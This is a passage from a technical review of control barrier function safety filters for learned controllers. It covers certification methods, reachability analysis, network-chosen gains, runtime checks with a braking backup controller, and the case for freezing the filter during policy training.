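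*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* makes the check part of the training. The method divides the state space into triangles with sampled states at their corners, then learns a barrier function that is linear on each triangle and a separate decay rate for each triangle. It tightens the barrier condition at the corners enough to guarantee that the condition holds throughout each triangle. Because of this, the method can find only safe sets in which the system can move strictly inward from every point of the boundary.

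*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies a whole QP filter after training. The certificate requires a worst-case value to be at least zero, and a semidefinite program (an optimization over matrices) computes a lower bound on that value. If the bound is at least zero, the filter keeps the system safe whatever command the policy sends. The policy can then change without a new check, but changing the filter's parameters requires one.

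### Reachability analysis

A certified filter may still trap a robot in front of an obstacle. Reachability analysis can detect this by computing a region that contains every state the system could be in at each future time. In *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) train a network to imitate the filter, to avoid solving a QP at every step. They then track a box around all the states the system could reach under this network, and enlarge it to allow for the imitation error.

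They tested the method on a robot that had to go around a circular obstacle and could get stuck on the obstacle's far side. They computed which of 12 boxes of starting states led to the goal and which led to the trap. This is stronger evidence than the drawn trajectories that Chen and colleagues relied on, because each box covers infinitely many starting states. But they set the allowance for imitation error to the largest error measured in training, and the error could be larger between the training points. If training changes the gain or the cost matrix, the network that imitates the filter also has to learn the changed filter.

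| Work | Number of states | Computing time | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 1.7 s to 36 min | Fixed at 1 |
| Mulagaleti and Del Prete | 2 | 6 to 15 s | One constant decay rate |
| *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* | 2 | Not reported | One decay rate per triangle |
| Ajeyemi and colleagues | 2 | 2 to 3 s for 9 to 12 boxes | Fixed |

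### Gains that come from a network

None of these studies tests a filter whose gains come from a network. Vertovec and colleagues used a gain of 1, so their certificates would indirectly cover such a filter if the network's output never fell below 1. The method with one decay rate per triangle comes closest to a gain that varies with the state, but it sets those rates by optimization rather than with a network trained with the policy.

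Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, train a network together with the policy. The network multiplies a fixed class-K function by a factor that depends on the state. They prove that the safe set is invariant if the product is zero at h = 0 and some control always satisfies all the constraints.

The first condition holds by construction, but Zhao and colleagues assume the second. Their network's output has no limits, so the factor could become negative. The filter would then require h to rise even when the state is well inside the safe set, which may be impossible. Keeping the factor at 1 or above would solve this problem inside the safe set, because they start from a barrier function that is already valid with the original class-K function.

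Certification is also limited to much smaller systems than training is. Derajić trains barrier functions for systems with up to 13 states, but calls them candidates. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points for two states, 100 million for four and 10²⁶ for 13. Methods that refine only the difficult regions need fewer points, but Mulagaleti and Del Prete report that their bound on the number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of states.

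A barrier function that fails a check can still be useful. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) searches a trained barrier function for a provably invariant set. The method may not find one, but any set it returns is safe to use. It works only for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

### Checks while the machine runs

For systems too large to certify, and for errors that a certificate leaves out, the filter can check itself during operation. At each update, the program can record

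- whether the QP had a solution;
- how much slack the filter used;
- whether the gains were within their limits;
- whether the model's last prediction was wrong by more than e.

A controller that plans several steps ahead should record the slack in its first planned step separately, because a sum over the whole plan would hide an immediate violation.

Solver failure often comes too late to serve as a warning, because the QP can still have a solution when a collision is already unavoidable. A better check is whether the machine could still avoid a collision after its next step.

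*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds a filter on this idea. Before the machine runs, a verifier proves that a simple backup controller keeps the system inside a certain set. At each update, the filter predicts the next state under the policy's command. If that state is still in the set, the filter passes the command on; otherwise, the backup controller takes over. The filter requires no QP and has no gain to train.

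For the vehicle, the backup controller can be full braking at 5 m/s², and the set contains all states from which full braking stops the vehicle before the wall. Suppose the vehicle is 10 m from the wall at 9.5 m/s, its control input updates every 0.1 s, and the policy outputs an acceleration of 5 m/s². One step later, the vehicle would be 9.0 m from the wall at 10 m/s and would need 10 m to stop, so the filter rejects the command. With full braking, it would be 9.1 m away at 9 m/s and would need 8.1 m to stop.

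The proof in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* applies to a neural network that approximates the dynamics, so a margin must cover the difference between that network and the real machine.

### Freezing the filter and training only the policy

Most of these precautions become simpler if training doesn't change the filter. The designer chooses the gains, certifies the filter once and then trains only the policy through it. If training changed the barrier function, every new version would need a new certificate. At 36 minutes per check, the longest time that Vertovec and colleagues report, checking 100 updates would take 60 hours.

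If the filter is frozen, penalizing its corrections can make the policy more cautious but cannot loosen the filter. The designer still has to remeasure the model's prediction errors after training, because the old margin may not suit the new policy.

Zhao and colleagues argue that hand-tuned filter parameters do not adapt to the controller and often make the result too conservative. In their test with a robot that controls its velocity directly, a QP filter with fixed parameters had a higher cost and took longer to run than their jointly trained controllers, which also satisfied all the constraints. However, their controllers replace the QP with a different way of correcting the command, which has trainable parts of its own, so the difference in cost may not come from the gains.

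*FAITH* trained a new policy through a frozen filter that had first been trained with another policy, and lost almost no performance. A poorly chosen fixed gain can reduce performance much more. For the vehicle that starts 10 m from the wall at 5 m/s, the squared distance to the wall, summed over the run, is about 100 with p1 = 0.5 and about 70 with p1 = 0.71. Training p1 within its legal range could therefore lower this loss by at most about 30%, and trying three or four constant values would achieve most of that reduction.

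Unlike the alpha-net, such a search cannot provide a gain that adapts to each situation. A designer who needs an adaptive gain can still freeze everything else and let a network choose the gain between a certified lower limit and the cap set by the time step.

The cost matrix never has to be frozen, because changing it does not affect the constraint. Training it together with the nominal controller can remove stable traps even if the gain stays fixed.
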